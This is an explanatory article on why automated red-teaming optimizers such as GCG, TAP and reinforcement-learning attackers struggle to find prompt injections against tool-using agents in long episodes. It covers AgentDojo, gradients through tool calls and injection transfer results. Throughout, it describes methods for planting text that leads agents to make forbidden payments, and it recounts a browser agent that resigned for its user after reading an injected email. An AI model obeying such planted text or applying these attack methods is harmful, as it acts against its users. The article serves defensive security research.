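# Why automated optimizers struggle to search long agentic episodes

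## What is an optimizer searching for when the target is an agent?

Automated red-teaming uses software to find inputs that make an AI system do something harmful, so that its developers can fix the weakness before anyone exploits it. The software relies on an optimizer, a procedure that proposes inputs, scores the system's behavior, and uses the scores to propose better inputs. Optimizers have worked well against chatbots, where one prompt yields one answer that a tester can score at once. They have more trouble with agents, which are language models that work through a task over many steps, calling software tools and reading the results. Much of that trouble comes from the structure of the search problem.

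### The agent loop

An agent is a language model running in a loop. A program gives the model an instruction and a list of tools, such as a mail client or a payment service. The model writes its reasoning and then a tool call. The program runs the call, appends the result to the text so far, and queries the model again. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's account of its coding agent, the loop repeats until the model stops calling tools and writes a message to the user. That message is often the least important result, since the tool calls may already have edited files or moved money.

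One complete run of this loop is an episode, the number of steps in it is its horizon, and the full record of what the model wrote and what the tools returned is its trajectory. The agent under test is the target. Anthropic, another AI developer, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A tester worried about harmful actions mostly cares about the outcome.

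*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes a structural weakness in the loop. The program flattens the whole conversation into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Only special markers separate the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool results, and nothing in the model's architecture keeps them apart. The model therefore processes a command inside an email through the same mechanism as a command from the user.

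### Prompt injection and AgentDojo

Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker plants text in material that the target will read, hoping to divert it from its user's task. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker is usually the user, who wants the model to produce prohibited content. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case in which a user's inbox held an email with instructions for the company's browser agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

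Prompt injection is the usual test case for optimizers aimed at agents. It suits them because the attacker controls a definite piece of text and the harm is an action that a program can check. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a testbed built around these two features. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, with 74 tools in total. Placeholders in the data, such as in the body of an email, mark where the attack text goes. Each environment has its own user tasks and attacker goals. The first version had 97 user tasks, and pairing each one with every attacker goal in its environment gave 629 test cases. Hofer and colleagues put the number of combinations at over 900 by 2026.

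AgentDojo scores an attack with a short deterministic function that inspects the environment after the episode, checking, for example, whether money left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred this to using a second language model as a judge, because an injection good enough to hijack the target might hijack the judge too. An attack succeeds only if the target is misled and is also competent enough to complete the attacker's task. Among 2024 models, the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had worked.

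AgentDojo's episodes are moderately long. User tasks require up to 18 tool calls, and attacker goals take one to 20 steps. Results from AgentDojo are therefore better evidence about episodes of that length than about the longest ones now in use.

### Why search instead of sampling?

A tester could run the agent on many ordinary tasks and count the failures, but confirming that failures are rare takes many runs. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) points out that confidence in a failure rate below ε takes at least 1/ε episodes. If a car company can tolerate one crash in 100 million miles, it has to drive about 100 million miles to find out whether its car meets that standard.

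They then measured how many fewer episodes a directed search needs. For one agent controlling a simulated humanoid, random testing needed about 110,000 episodes in the median case to find a starting posture from which the agent fell, while their search needed 33. The search used a predictor trained on earlier versions of the same agent, which fell more often and in related ways. Across the agents they tested, the search reduced the number of episodes by a median factor of 3,100 for the humanoid and 198 for a simulated car.

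Language models raise the same problem at a larger scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, observe that a typical evaluation set holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, used brute force, drawing 50 million responses to a single prompt so that they could expect about 500 examples of a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 responses. This was feasible because the model was tiny and each response was at most 50 tokens long, whereas with an agent each sample would be a whole episode.

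Security testers have a further reason to search because attackers don't choose their inputs at random or limit themselves to old ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested two defenses that rely on careful prompting, first with AgentDojo's fixed attacks and then with a search adapted to the defense. The fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, while the adapted search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Across 12 defenses of various kinds, most with near-zero attack success rates in earlier reports, the paper's attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against the majority.

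### The objective

Suppose an office agent has a 40-step task: go through a month of supplier correspondence, reconcile the invoices with a ledger, and pay those that a manager has approved. At step 6 it reads a shared document that outsiders can edit. At step 35 it has the payment tool at hand and could make a forbidden payment, to an account nobody approved. The optimizer controls the text x in the document and nothing else. Its objective is

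J(x) = E[R(τ)]

where τ is the trajectory, including the final state, and R(τ) is the score: 1 if the ledger shows the forbidden payment at the end, 0 if it does not. E is the average over all the episodes that could follow once x is in place. With a score of 0 or 1, J(x) is just the probability that the attack works.

Jones and colleagues call the chat version of this quantity the elicitation probability of a prompt. Uesato and colleagues use the same quantity, with x as the starting condition of a simulation and a single variable for all the randomness in the agent and environment. They show that an attacker who wants a failure in as few episodes as possible should find the x with the highest J(x) and run it repeatedly, which takes 1/J(x) episodes on average.

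The awkward part is what the average contains. Stanford CS 224R's *Policy Gradients* (2025), a set of course slides on reinforcement learning, factors the probability of a trajectory into an agent's choices and the world's responses. With a planted text the same factorization reads

p(τ | x) = p(s₁ | x) · ∏ₜ [ π(aₜ | hₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the state of the environment at step t: the inbox, the documents, the ledger and the latest tool result. The target writes aₜ at that step after reading hₜ, which contains the user's instruction and all earlier steps and tool results. The factor π is the target's probability of writing aₜ, and P is the environment's probability of moving to the next state. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) splits the target's part further, into a passage of reasoning and then an action that depends on it, so each step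 includes two draws from the target.

In the formula, x enters only through s₁, as a document in a folder. The target's first six choices cannot depend on x, because the target has not read it yet. From step 7 onward, the text is part of hₜ and can influence every choice, either directly or through its effect on what the target wrote earlier. There are 29 such choices up to and including step 35. Reinforcement learning normally improves an agent by changing π, but an attacker cannot change the target's π and has to change x instead.

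A chat jailbreak needs far less machinery. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, treat the one-answer setting as a degenerate decision problem with a horizon of 1: the model sees a prompt, writes a response a, and the episode is over. The objective shrinks to

J(x) = E[r(a)], with a drawn from π(· | x)

and the environment's factor P drops out. There is even a shortcut. If the attacker will settle for one particular answer and can see the model's output probabilities, a single pass through the model gives the probability of that answer without any sampling.

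Attackers have no comparable shortcut for finding the probability of a payment at step 35, so they often optimize something easier. Hofer and colleagues write the attacker's problem as maximizing the probability of a chosen output, given a context that contains the injection. For their gradient-based attack, the chosen output is a sentence in which the target agrees to the attacker's request. This is a surrogate objective, and a target may agree to make a payment and then fail to make it, so they judge success by AgentDojo's check on the final state.

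### Three families of optimizer

Nasr and colleagues describe most automated attacks as a single loop (propose, score, select, update) and sort them by how they carry it out.

Gradient-based methods use the target's derivatives to help choose which input tokens to replace. The best known is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which needs full access to the model's weights. In its original form, it ran 500 rounds of 512 queries, about a quarter of a million in total, to tune a 20-token suffix. That is feasible when each query is one pass through a model, but impractical when each is a 40-step episode. Even for single answers, Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks unreliable, because text is discrete and a small change of wording can shift a model's behavior unpredictably.

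Search guided by an attacker model needs only the target's visible behavior. One language model writes candidate injections, the target responds, and a judge model scores the response. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker model writes several variations of each surviving candidate, and the procedure discards the weak ones. Nasr and colleagues used a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggested the mutations. The attacker model's weights stay the same throughout, so it can learn about the target only from the text it reads.

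The third family trains the attacker model itself by reinforcement learning. The attacker writes injections and receives a reward that depends on what the target did. A policy-gradient update then makes the rewarded choices more likely; Nasr and colleagues used one called GRPO. OpenAI trains an attacker this way against its browser agent, partly because the method can in principle use a reward that arrives only at the end of a long episode. Training stores what the attacker learns in its weights, but it requires a great many episodes.

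None of the three has made people unnecessary. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 human red-teamers, who succeeded in every scenario they faced.

### Five obstacles in one episode

The office agent runs into all the difficulties that make long episodes hard to search:

- Steps that cannot be differentiated: between the document and the ledger lie tool calls, which are ordinary software, so no chain of derivatives leads from the payment back to the words of x.
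- Randomness: the same document may produce the payment in one episode and not in the next, so a single run says little about J(x).
- Rare success: if the payment needs all 29 choices to go the attacker's way, and each does so nine times in ten, only about 5 percent of episodes end in a payment and the rest all score zero.
- Credit assignment: one score at step 40 does not reveal whether the attack failed at step 7, when the target first read the text, or at step 34.
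- Limited context: 40 steps of reasoning and tool results may be more text than the attacker model can take in, though it has to learn from that record what to change.

### Two kinds of length

Researchers use "long-horizon" to mean two things. In the office example, the attacker acts once, before the episode starts, and "long" refers to the steps the target takes afterward. OpenAI reports attacks of this kind that steer an agent through harmful workflows of tens or even hundreds of steps.

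*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who intervenes repeatedly. It models an interaction as a series of rounds, each with a user instruction, an agent action, an observation from the environment and a reply. A malicious user can replace several of the instructions. An outsider can replace several of the observations, for example by planting text in successive web pages, and can adapt each text to what the target has done so far. The paper groups AgentDojo with benchmarks that mostly test static, single-turn attacks, even though an AgentDojo task may take 18 tool calls, because it counts the attacker's turns rather than the target's.

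With repeated interventions, the optimizer must find a sequence x₁, …, x_N, or a rule for choosing each text based on what came before. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation*, which covers safety testing in general, describes searching for a sequence of disturbances as much more challenging than searching for a single one. But repeated interventions also let the attacker see partway through whether the target is drifting in the wanted direction and change course, and Jiang and colleagues regard this adaptation as the reason such attacks are more effective. If the attacker plants only one document and the target ignores it at step 7, the attacker can add nothing during the remaining 33 steps and has to wait for a new episode to make any correction.

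## Why can a gradient not be followed through a tool call?

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that enters a calculation. Each slope is the rate at which the result changes when that number moves slightly. Nearly every operation inside a neural network is smooth, so a computer can work backward from the result to the inputs, multiplying slopes along the way. Developers train models with this procedure, called backpropagation. An attacker who has a model's weights can use it to estimate which changes to a prompt would make a given answer more likely. In the office agent's episode, though, much of what happens between the planted document and the payment is outside any neural network.

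### How GCG uses a gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG as a jailbreak for chatbots. The attacker appends a suffix to a harmful request and searches for the suffix that makes a chosen reply most likely. The quantity to minimize, called the loss, is the negative log-probability of a fixed target string y*:

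L(x) = −log p(y* | x)

The attacker fixes y* in advance, so the model only has to assign a probability to each token of y* in turn, without generating any text. Those probabilities vary smoothly with the numbers that enter the model.

Tokens are not numbers that can move slightly, and no token lies a tenth of the way from "bank" to "river". GCG therefore represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. The model's arithmetic would also accept fractions in that list, so the slopes exist even though no text corresponds to the fractions. One round then goes as follows:

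1. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the one-hot vector at every position in the suffix. This estimates, for every token in the vocabulary, how much the loss would fall if that token replaced the current one.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the largest predicted fall.
3. Draw a batch of single-token substitutions at random from the shortlists.
4. Run the model on each resulting candidate and compute its exact loss.
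5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start the next round from it.

GCG uses the gradient only to draw up the shortlist. The gradient gives a straight-line estimate that is accurate for tiny changes. Replacing a token is a large change, so GCG checks every candidate in step 4 before accepting it. The details of the search matter a good deal. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, picked one position in advance each round and tried substitutions only there. It got Vicuna, an open chatbot, to produce the exact target string in 25 percent of cases, compared with 88 percent for GCG.

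### Where the chain breaks

Suppose the attacker has the office agent's weights and wants to compute the gradient of the final score R with respect to the tokens of the document x.

A small difficulty arises before the target reads the text. A shared document stores characters, which the target's software must split into tokens again. Hofer and colleagues note that a token sequence found by the optimizer can turn into a string that splits differently when it is read back. They reject any candidate that fails this round trip, and they allow only printable ASCII characters so that the text survives the formats that tools use. An optimizer could avoid the discreteness of tokens by searching over arbitrary vectors that need not match any word, which Akar (2026) calls soft tokens in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, but these vectors can't be written into a document.

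At step 6 the target opens the document, and at step 7 it starts to write. The probability of each possible next token is a smooth function of x, so the gradient can be followed up to this point. Then the program draws one token from those probabilities and feeds it back to the model. If we hold the random draw fixed and shift the probabilities slightly, the program almost always picks the same token, so the slope is zero. Occasionally it picks a different one, and the text changes abruptly. The program draws every token of the target's reasoning and tool call this way.

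Next the program parses what the target wrote. The text either contains a valid tool call or doesn't, so a missing bracket can turn a payment into an error message. If the call is valid, ordinary software runs it. A payment service, for example, looks up an account, compares strings, and follows one branch of its code or another. It returns a result but no derivatives. If the service runs on someone else's server, the attacker also cannot inspect its code. Access to the code would not help much, because an account number is only a label, and changing one digit selects somebody else's account.

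Finally, the tool's result reaches the target as new tokens, and the target samples again. This sequence repeats at every step until the payment at step 35. The final score adds one more jump, from 0 to 1.

Averaging the slopes from many episodes does not give a usable gradient. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of why. Let the score be 1 if θ + w is at least zero and 0 otherwise, where θ is the number under the optimizer's control and w is random noise. In any single run, a tiny change in θ almost never changes the score, so the slope is 0, and so is the average of the slopes over many runs. Yet the probability of scoring 1 rises smoothly with θ, so the average score does have a slope, which this estimate misses. Because every run gives the same slope, the estimate also has no variance and looks reliable.

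The same is true of the office agent. A slight change to the document leaves most episodes unchanged, but it may raise the share that ends in a payment from 5 percent to 6. The optimizer needs that difference, which does not appear in the slopes of single episodes.

### What a recorded episode can and cannot provide

An attacker can avoid the breaks in the gradient by recording one episode, freezing everything in it except x, and computing the gradient of something the target wrote later. Hofer and colleagues set up GCG this way, with the system prompt, the user's request and the tool definitions fixed, so the optimizer changes only the injected tokens.

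This is sound for the target's first reply after it reads the document, because the steps before it do not depend on x. At later steps, changing x can falsify the record. Let h stand for what the target wrote and what the tools returned from step 7 to step 34, and let g(h, x) be the probability that the target writes the payment call at step 35, given that history and the document. The overall probability of the call is

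G(x) = Σₕ p(h | x) · g(h, x)

If x can vary smoothly, as GCG pretends it can, the product rule gives

∇G(x) = Σₕ p(h | x) · ∇g(h, x) + Σₕ g(h, x) · ∇p(h | x)

A gradient taken through a recording estimates only the first sum, which is the document's direct effect with everything in between held fixed. This effect exists because the document is still in the target's context at step 35. The second sum is the document's effect on what happened in between, and it may well be larger. Suppose the document leads the target to write a wrong account number in its notes at step 7, and at step 35 the target pays whatever account is in the notes. The recorded gradient then misses almost all of the document's influence, because that influence comes through h.

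GCG's exact check in step 4 does not fix this, because it would test each candidate against a history that the candidate might never have produced. A valid check would rerun the whole episode for every candidate, and GCG tries far too many candidates for that.

### Optimizing a sentence instead of a payment

Someone has to choose the fixed target string that GCG's loss needs. Zou and colleagues chose an opening sentence that agrees to the request and repeats it, expecting a model that started this way to continue. They decided against a complete harmful answer because many other answers would serve equally well, the model might be more likely to give one of those, and the string would fit only one request. A bare "Sure" was too loose a target, because a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" more likely.

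Hofer and colleagues used their sentence of agreement as the target string, although the obvious target for an agent is the tool call itself. They avoided the call because calls in JSON, a structured data format, take many tokens and break easily. The sentence also worked better than the call in a comparison on a reduced set of tasks.

A sentence of agreement is still only a proxy for what the attacker wants. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) call this kind of objective inconsistent, meaning that a lower loss does not guarantee a stronger attack. In one example, GCG raised the probability of the target opening above 60 percent on Gemma 1.1 7B, a small Google model, but the model then finished its answer harmlessly.

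Agents have more ways to satisfy the surrogate without achieving the goal. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Learning to Inject* that a higher probability of compliance does not imply the right tool call, because the call must also carry the right arguments. The office agent might write at step 7 that it will make the payment, but it still has to choose the payment tool at step 35 and fill in the correct account and amount. In the 27 steps between, it may notice that no manager approved the invoice, stop to ask the user, or lose track of the request.

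Hofer and colleagues' experiments with TAP give some idea of how often a model's stated intent differs from its actions. A judge model scored the target's first response by how far the target seemed to intend to follow the injected goal. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the judge recognized every attack that went on to succeed, but only 52 percent of the attacks it counted as successes had changed the environment in the intended way. The judge's own errors account for some of that gap, so the figure is only a rough guide to the weakness of the surrogate.

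A different surrogate can have a similar problem. Akar replaced GCG's target string with a target pattern of activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads. The pattern came from a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior in a particular way. The optimized suffixes almost perfectly reproduced the effect of a vector that makes a model answer in German. With a vector that suppresses refusals, the suffixes mostly got models to avoid stock refusal phrases but did less well under a stricter classifier of harmful answers.

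### A gradient that goes around the environment

There is a way to optimize the real objective without any slope from the environment. It requires a change in what the optimizer adjusts. Instead of a single text, let the attacker adjust a model with weights φ that writes text x with probability q(x). The objective becomes the average score over the texts the attacker model writes and the episodes that follow:

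E[R] = Σₓ Σ_τ q(x) · p(τ | x) · R(τ)

Here p(τ | x) is the probability of the trajectory from the previous section, the product of all the target's choices π and all the environment's responses P. Neither π nor P depends on φ, because the attacker model's weights affect which document gets planted and nothing else. So when the attacker differentiates with respect to φ, the derivative falls only on q:

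∇E[R] = Σₓ Σ_τ ∇q(x) · p(τ | x) · R(τ)

The slope of a logarithm gives ∇log q(x) = ∇q(x) / q(x), which means that ∇q(x) = q(x) · ∇log q(x). Substituting this in turns the sum back into an average:

∇E[R] = Σₓ Σ_τ q(x) · p(τ | x) · R(τ) · ∇log q(x) = E[R(τ) · ∇log q(x)]

This is the score-function identity, and the estimator built on it is usually called REINFORCE. The environment's probabilities remain in the sum only as weights, and running episodes supplies those weights because likely trajectories occur more often. The estimator therefore requires neither P nor its derivative. It only requires the derivative of log q(x), which backpropagation through the attacker model provides.

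A case with two documents shows that the identity gives the correct slope on average. Suppose document A leads to a payment in 5 percent of episodes and document B in 1 percent, and the attacker writes A with probability q and B with probability 1 − q. The average score is 0.05q + 0.01(1 − q), so its slope with respect to q is 0.04. Under the identity, each success with A contributes 1/q and each success with B contributes −1/(1 − q). The attacker can therefore estimate the slope by counting payments, and the estimate averages q × 0.05/q − (1 − q) × 0.01/(1 − q), which is also 0.04.

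*Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) compares the score-function estimator with the pathwise estimator, which writes the whole trajectory as a function of the parameters and some random noise and differentiates through it. The pathwise estimator needs a derivative at every step and goes wrong when the reward jumps. The score-function estimator needs only the value of R at the end, and Suh and colleagues prove that under mild conditions it stays correct on average even when the dynamics are discontinuous. However, its estimates are noisy, so it needs more episodes.

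Chen and colleagues apply the idea to prompt injection. Their attacker, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, writes a suffix token by token. The target runs its task only after the suffix is complete, and AgentDojo's check on the environment then supplies the score. The method requires query access to the target but not its weights.

An attacker who does have the weights can use the identity in another way. Geisler and colleagues have no attacker model. For a single answer a, they differentiate the target's own log-probability with respect to the prompt:

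∇ₓE[r(a)] = E[r(a) · ∇ₓ log π(a | x)]

GCG can use this objective in place of the loss on a fixed string. It then adjusts the prompt to make answers that score above average more likely and the others less likely. On Llama 3 8B, a chatbot from Meta, the change roughly doubled GCG's success rate, and against a version with an added defense it raised the rate from 2 percent to 50 percent. Almost no random sample is harmful at the start, so the method gains part of its efficiency by including the old affirmative string as one of at most four samples.

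The formula extends to an episode if log π(a | x) becomes a sum over everything the target wrote after reading the document. The tools again drop out of the gradient, provided they pass the document along without altering it in ways that depend on its content. So a gradient of J(x) with respect to the text exists in this relaxed sense, and an attacker with the weights could estimate it without differentiating through any tool call.

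### Would a differentiable environment help?

If the problem is that tools have no derivatives, one could try replacing them with differentiable software. Robotics researchers have already built differentiable physics simulators, which compute both how objects move and the gradient of the outcome with respect to the controls. Their experience is the best available guide to what an attacker would gain from a differentiable mail server or bank.

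Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, explain the basic difficulty. Each simulation step turns the current state into the next one, and the slopes of that step form a matrix called a Jacobian. By the chain rule, the slope of the final state with respect to an early one is the product of all the Jacobians in between:

∂s_T/∂s_k = A_{T−1} · A_{T−2} · … · A_k

Products of many factors tend to explode or vanish. If each step magnifies a small change by 10 percent, 29 steps magnify it about 16 times, and 400 steps magnify it by a factor of more than 10¹⁶. If each step shrinks the change by 10 percent, 29 steps leave about a twentieth of it and 400 leave essentially nothing. A system that keeps magnifying small differences is chaotic, and its gradient can be exact but useless, because it is accurate only within a neighborhood far smaller than any update the optimizer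 would make.

Metz and colleagues tried to train Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, by backpropagating its reward through 400 steps of a physics simulator. An extensive search over settings found none that produced a useful way of moving, and limiting the size of the gradients did not help. Cutting the chain of steps into short segments worked, but only within a narrow range of lengths. PPO, a standard policy-gradient method that uses no derivatives of the simulator, easily outperformed all of these attempts. For an injection attack, cutting the chain would often remove the links the optimizer needs, such as those connecting a document read at step 6 to a payment at step 35.

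Jumps cause a separate problem, which simulator designers often try to fix by softening them, for instance by replacing an abrupt contact between two objects with a steep but continuous force. Suh and colleagues show that this can leave the optimizer no better off. The steeper the slope, the narrower the region that isn't flat, so a modest number of samples usually all miss that region and consistently give a gradient of zero. They call this empirical bias. In one test, they optimized the forces on a block so that it would push a second block to a goal position, and they modeled the contact between the two as a spring. With a soft spring, gradients from the simulator beat the score-function estimator, but when the spring was 100 times stiffer, the score-function estimator did better. A payment service softened in the same way would either behave like a real one and have useless slopes almost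 everywhere, or have helpful slopes but accept partly valid payments.

Researchers still debate how much the jumps matter compared with the long products. Onoda and colleagues repeated Suh and colleagues' experiments and confirmed the effect, but on standard robotics tasks they got strong results just by weighting the two estimators at each time step according to their variance, without trying to detect jumps. Bias from discontinuities seemed to matter very little in those tasks. This result is more encouraging for robotics, where most of a trajectory is smooth, than for agents, whose trajectories contain a sampled token or a program branch at every turn.

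In *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026) survey the field and find substantial evidence that methods that don't use simulator derivatives can outperform methods that do, even when the derivatives are correct. They also warn that a simulator's gradient may describe a different object from the one the user cares about. This warning applies fairly strongly to a learned simulator, a neural network trained to imitate a tool, because its gradient describes the network and not the tool.

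Such a mismatch does not always prevent successful optimization. In one of Shu and colleagues' experiments, an optimizer fitted the stiffness of a chain of springs using either the exact derivative of what the solver had computed or the derivative of the equation it was approximating. When the solver made only one pass, the mismatched gradient left about eight times as much error. From two passes onward, they could not tell the results apart, although at two passes the gradients still pointed in noticeably different directions. A decent approximation can therefore be enough when the quantities are continuous. It is less useful for account numbers and file names, where a small error can identify the wrong account or file. If an imitation bank gets one digit of an account number wrong, it also gets the payment wrong.

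Metz and colleagues see more promise in learned models that replace a long iterated process with a shallow calculation, for example by predicting the eventual reward after only a few simulated steps. An attacker could train a network to predict from the document alone whether a payment will follow, much as Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor of falls for their simulated humanoid. The network's gradient would be easy to compute. But to train it, the attacker would need examples of documents that worked, and the search would favor documents that the network overrates.

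### Passing feedback from one text to the next

"Textual gradient" methods imitate backpropagation using written comments instead of derivatives. A language model reads a poor answer and writes a comment on how to improve it, turns the comment into advice about the prompt that produced the answer, and then rewrites the prompt. Software packages link these comments across the steps of a larger system, much as the chain rule links derivatives. Tool calls don't block this process, because a comment can refer to anything in the record.

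Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether the comments behave like gradients. They optimized prompts for science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic, and in some runs they deliberately gave the optimizer wrong answers labeled as correct. Following a true gradient of a wrong loss should make the prompt worse, but they found no significant drop in accuracy from training on wrong answers. The chain of comments also did not reliably beat a single request for a better prompt, and did significantly better only on the logic puzzles in one setup. Some comparisons used only five runs each and could have missed real effects. The prompts often did improve, and Melcer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the optimizer picked up general advice about format and reasoning and rarely learned from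 particular errors. For an attacker, a textual gradient is therefore a form of search guided by a language model, with no guarantee that a small step in the suggested direction helps.

*GBC* (Yang, Alrabah and colleagues, 2026) uses real derivatives to help improve systems in which several language models pass text to one another. For each text a model wrote, the method computes how sensitive that text's probability was to each earlier text the model had read, and by default keeps only the most influential one. Repeating this backward from the final answer gives a path of likely causes. Another language model then uses the path and a written description of the error to revise the prompts. On MultiWOZ, a set of dialogues about bookings and travel, a system built on Qwen-3-32B tracked the user's request exactly in 54.4 percent of turns, up from 28.9 percent. Results with Llama-3.3-70B were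 more mixed, and with one version of the method the rate of fully successful dialogues fell from 57 to 54 percent.

This method computes each derivative within a single model as it processes one recorded text. The derivative measures how much an earlier message influenced the recorded output. It doesn't measure what a different message would have led to, so the language model that revises the prompts can only predict that.

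## Do gradients help against tool-using agents in practice?

An optimizer can compute a gradient only as far as the target's first reply after reading the planted text. That could still be useful, since a target that agrees to a request at step 7 is presumably more likely to carry it out at step 35. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, counts 14 papers that optimize injections automatically, six with gradients and eight without. Hofer and colleagues provide the most direct comparison on agents that run tools, having tried the gradient-based GCG and the gradient-free TAP on the same AgentDojo tasks.

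### GCG and TAP on the same tasks

In each of AgentDojo's four environments, they paired each of five user tasks with each of four attacker goals, for a total of 80 pairs. The targets were Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, two open models with about four billion parameters each, and GPT-5, OpenAI's frontier model at the time. They ran each optimization four times with different random seeds and tested every resulting injection in six episodes.

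GCG could adjust 30 tokens, 15 before a plain statement of the attacker's goal and 15 after it. It ran for 800 steps with 256 candidates per step, or about 205,000 candidates per run. TAP used GPT-5 as its attacker model and GPT-5-mini as its judge, and its settings allowed little more than 100 candidates per run. Both methods had a universal version, in which one wording must work for many pairs of tasks and goals. The universal versions were trained on 18 pairs from three environments, with the travel agency held out for testing.

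Hofer and colleagues also repeated the TAP runs with GPT-5-mini as the attacker model. The average success rates were:

| Target and type of attack | GCG | TAP, GPT-5 as attacker | TAP, GPT-5-mini as attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, single task | 23.0% | 44.6% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, universal | 24.1% | 45.2% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5, single task | under 1% | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5, universal | under 1% | 4.7% | 0.4% |

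With GPT-5 as the attacker model, TAP succeeded almost twice as often as GCG on Qwen3-4B. It was also faster. A single-task run took about 0.6 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for GCG on one high-end GPU, and a universal run took 2.4 hours, compared with 21.9. GCG's one good result was in the office suite, where its universal version matched or beat TAP.

This direct comparison covers only one small model. Hofer and colleagues could not run TAP on Gemma3-4B because they found no way to serve that model with tool calls. They could not run GCG on GPT-5, whose weights are private, so the GCG figures for GPT-5 come from injections optimized on the open models.

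The last column of the table shows that with the weaker attacker model, universal TAP did less than half as well as universal GCG. TAP's lead therefore depends heavily on the attacker model's existing ability to write persuasive instructions. GCG starts without that ability and has to find its 30 tokens by trial and error.

### Injections that move to another model

To use gradients against a closed model, an attacker has to optimize an injection on an open model and hope that it transfers. Hofer and colleagues tested this on 20 task pairs, choosing cases in which GCG had already worked on Qwen3-4B. On that model, the selected single-task injections succeeded 61 percent of the time and the universal ones 48 percent. On Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, the rates were 25 and 36 percent, respectively. On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, they were below 2 percent. Universal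 injections did somewhat better on Gemini 2.5 Flash, succeeding 8 percent of the time.

All of these injections came from a single source model, and Hofer and colleagues note that optimizing on several at once might transfer better. Gradients make that awkward because they are tied to one model's list of tokens, and different developers use different lists. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, avoid the problem with a random search that needs only each model's output probabilities. Jailbreaks they optimized on several open chatbots together worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 83 percent of cases, compared with 54 percent for a version of GCG built for transfer. On GPT-4 Turbo, the rates were 22 and 20 percent. These tests used chat requests to models that are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current agents.

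### Random proposals instead of gradients

TAP and GCG differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show what the gradient contributes. Hofer and colleagues therefore ran an ablation that changed only how GCG picks token substitutions. They picked them at random instead of from the gradient's shortlist, and still computed each candidate's exact loss.

GCG with random proposals did at least as well as standard GCG. On the Slack and office tasks with Qwen3-4B, the random version succeeded about 33 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for the standard version. It succeeded at least once in four attempts on about 67 percent of task pairs, compared with 50 percent. Because the test covered only one model and two environments, this is weak evidence that random proposals are better, but fairly good evidence that the gradient contributed little.

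Other design choices mattered more. In the office suite, putting the adjustable tokens on both sides of the attacker's goal gave a success rate of about 14 percent, compared with 8 percent when all 30 came before it and 3 percent when all 30 came after. The target string had a similar effect. On a reduced set of tasks, aiming for a sentence of agreement gave about 13 percent, and aiming for the literal tool call gave about 5 percent. The tool-call target worked on nearly as many task pairs but much less reliably. It succeeded at least once in four attempts on 30 percent of pairs, compared with 35 percent for the agreement target.

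Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) had already run a similar test without agents in *May I have your Attention?* They took 50 ordinary instructions with accompanying data, planted a command in the data, and optimized a 20-token suffix to make the model print a particular word. Both versions of the search started from the same random suffixes and ran for 500 rounds with 512 candidates per round. In single runs, either version could beat the other by a wide margin. As they averaged over more starting points per instruction, up to five, the differences shrank toward zero. A researcher who ran each version only once could easily have concluded that gradients help a lot or that they hurt.

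Ignoring the gradient slows the search very little, partly because the search computes the exact loss of each candidate it samples. If only one substitution in a hundred lowers the loss, a random batch of 512 contains at least one improvement 99.4 percent of the time, and the search will find it. A gradient can speed this up only by pointing to larger improvements, and Pandya and colleagues suggest that the loss is too irregular for a local slope to do that well.

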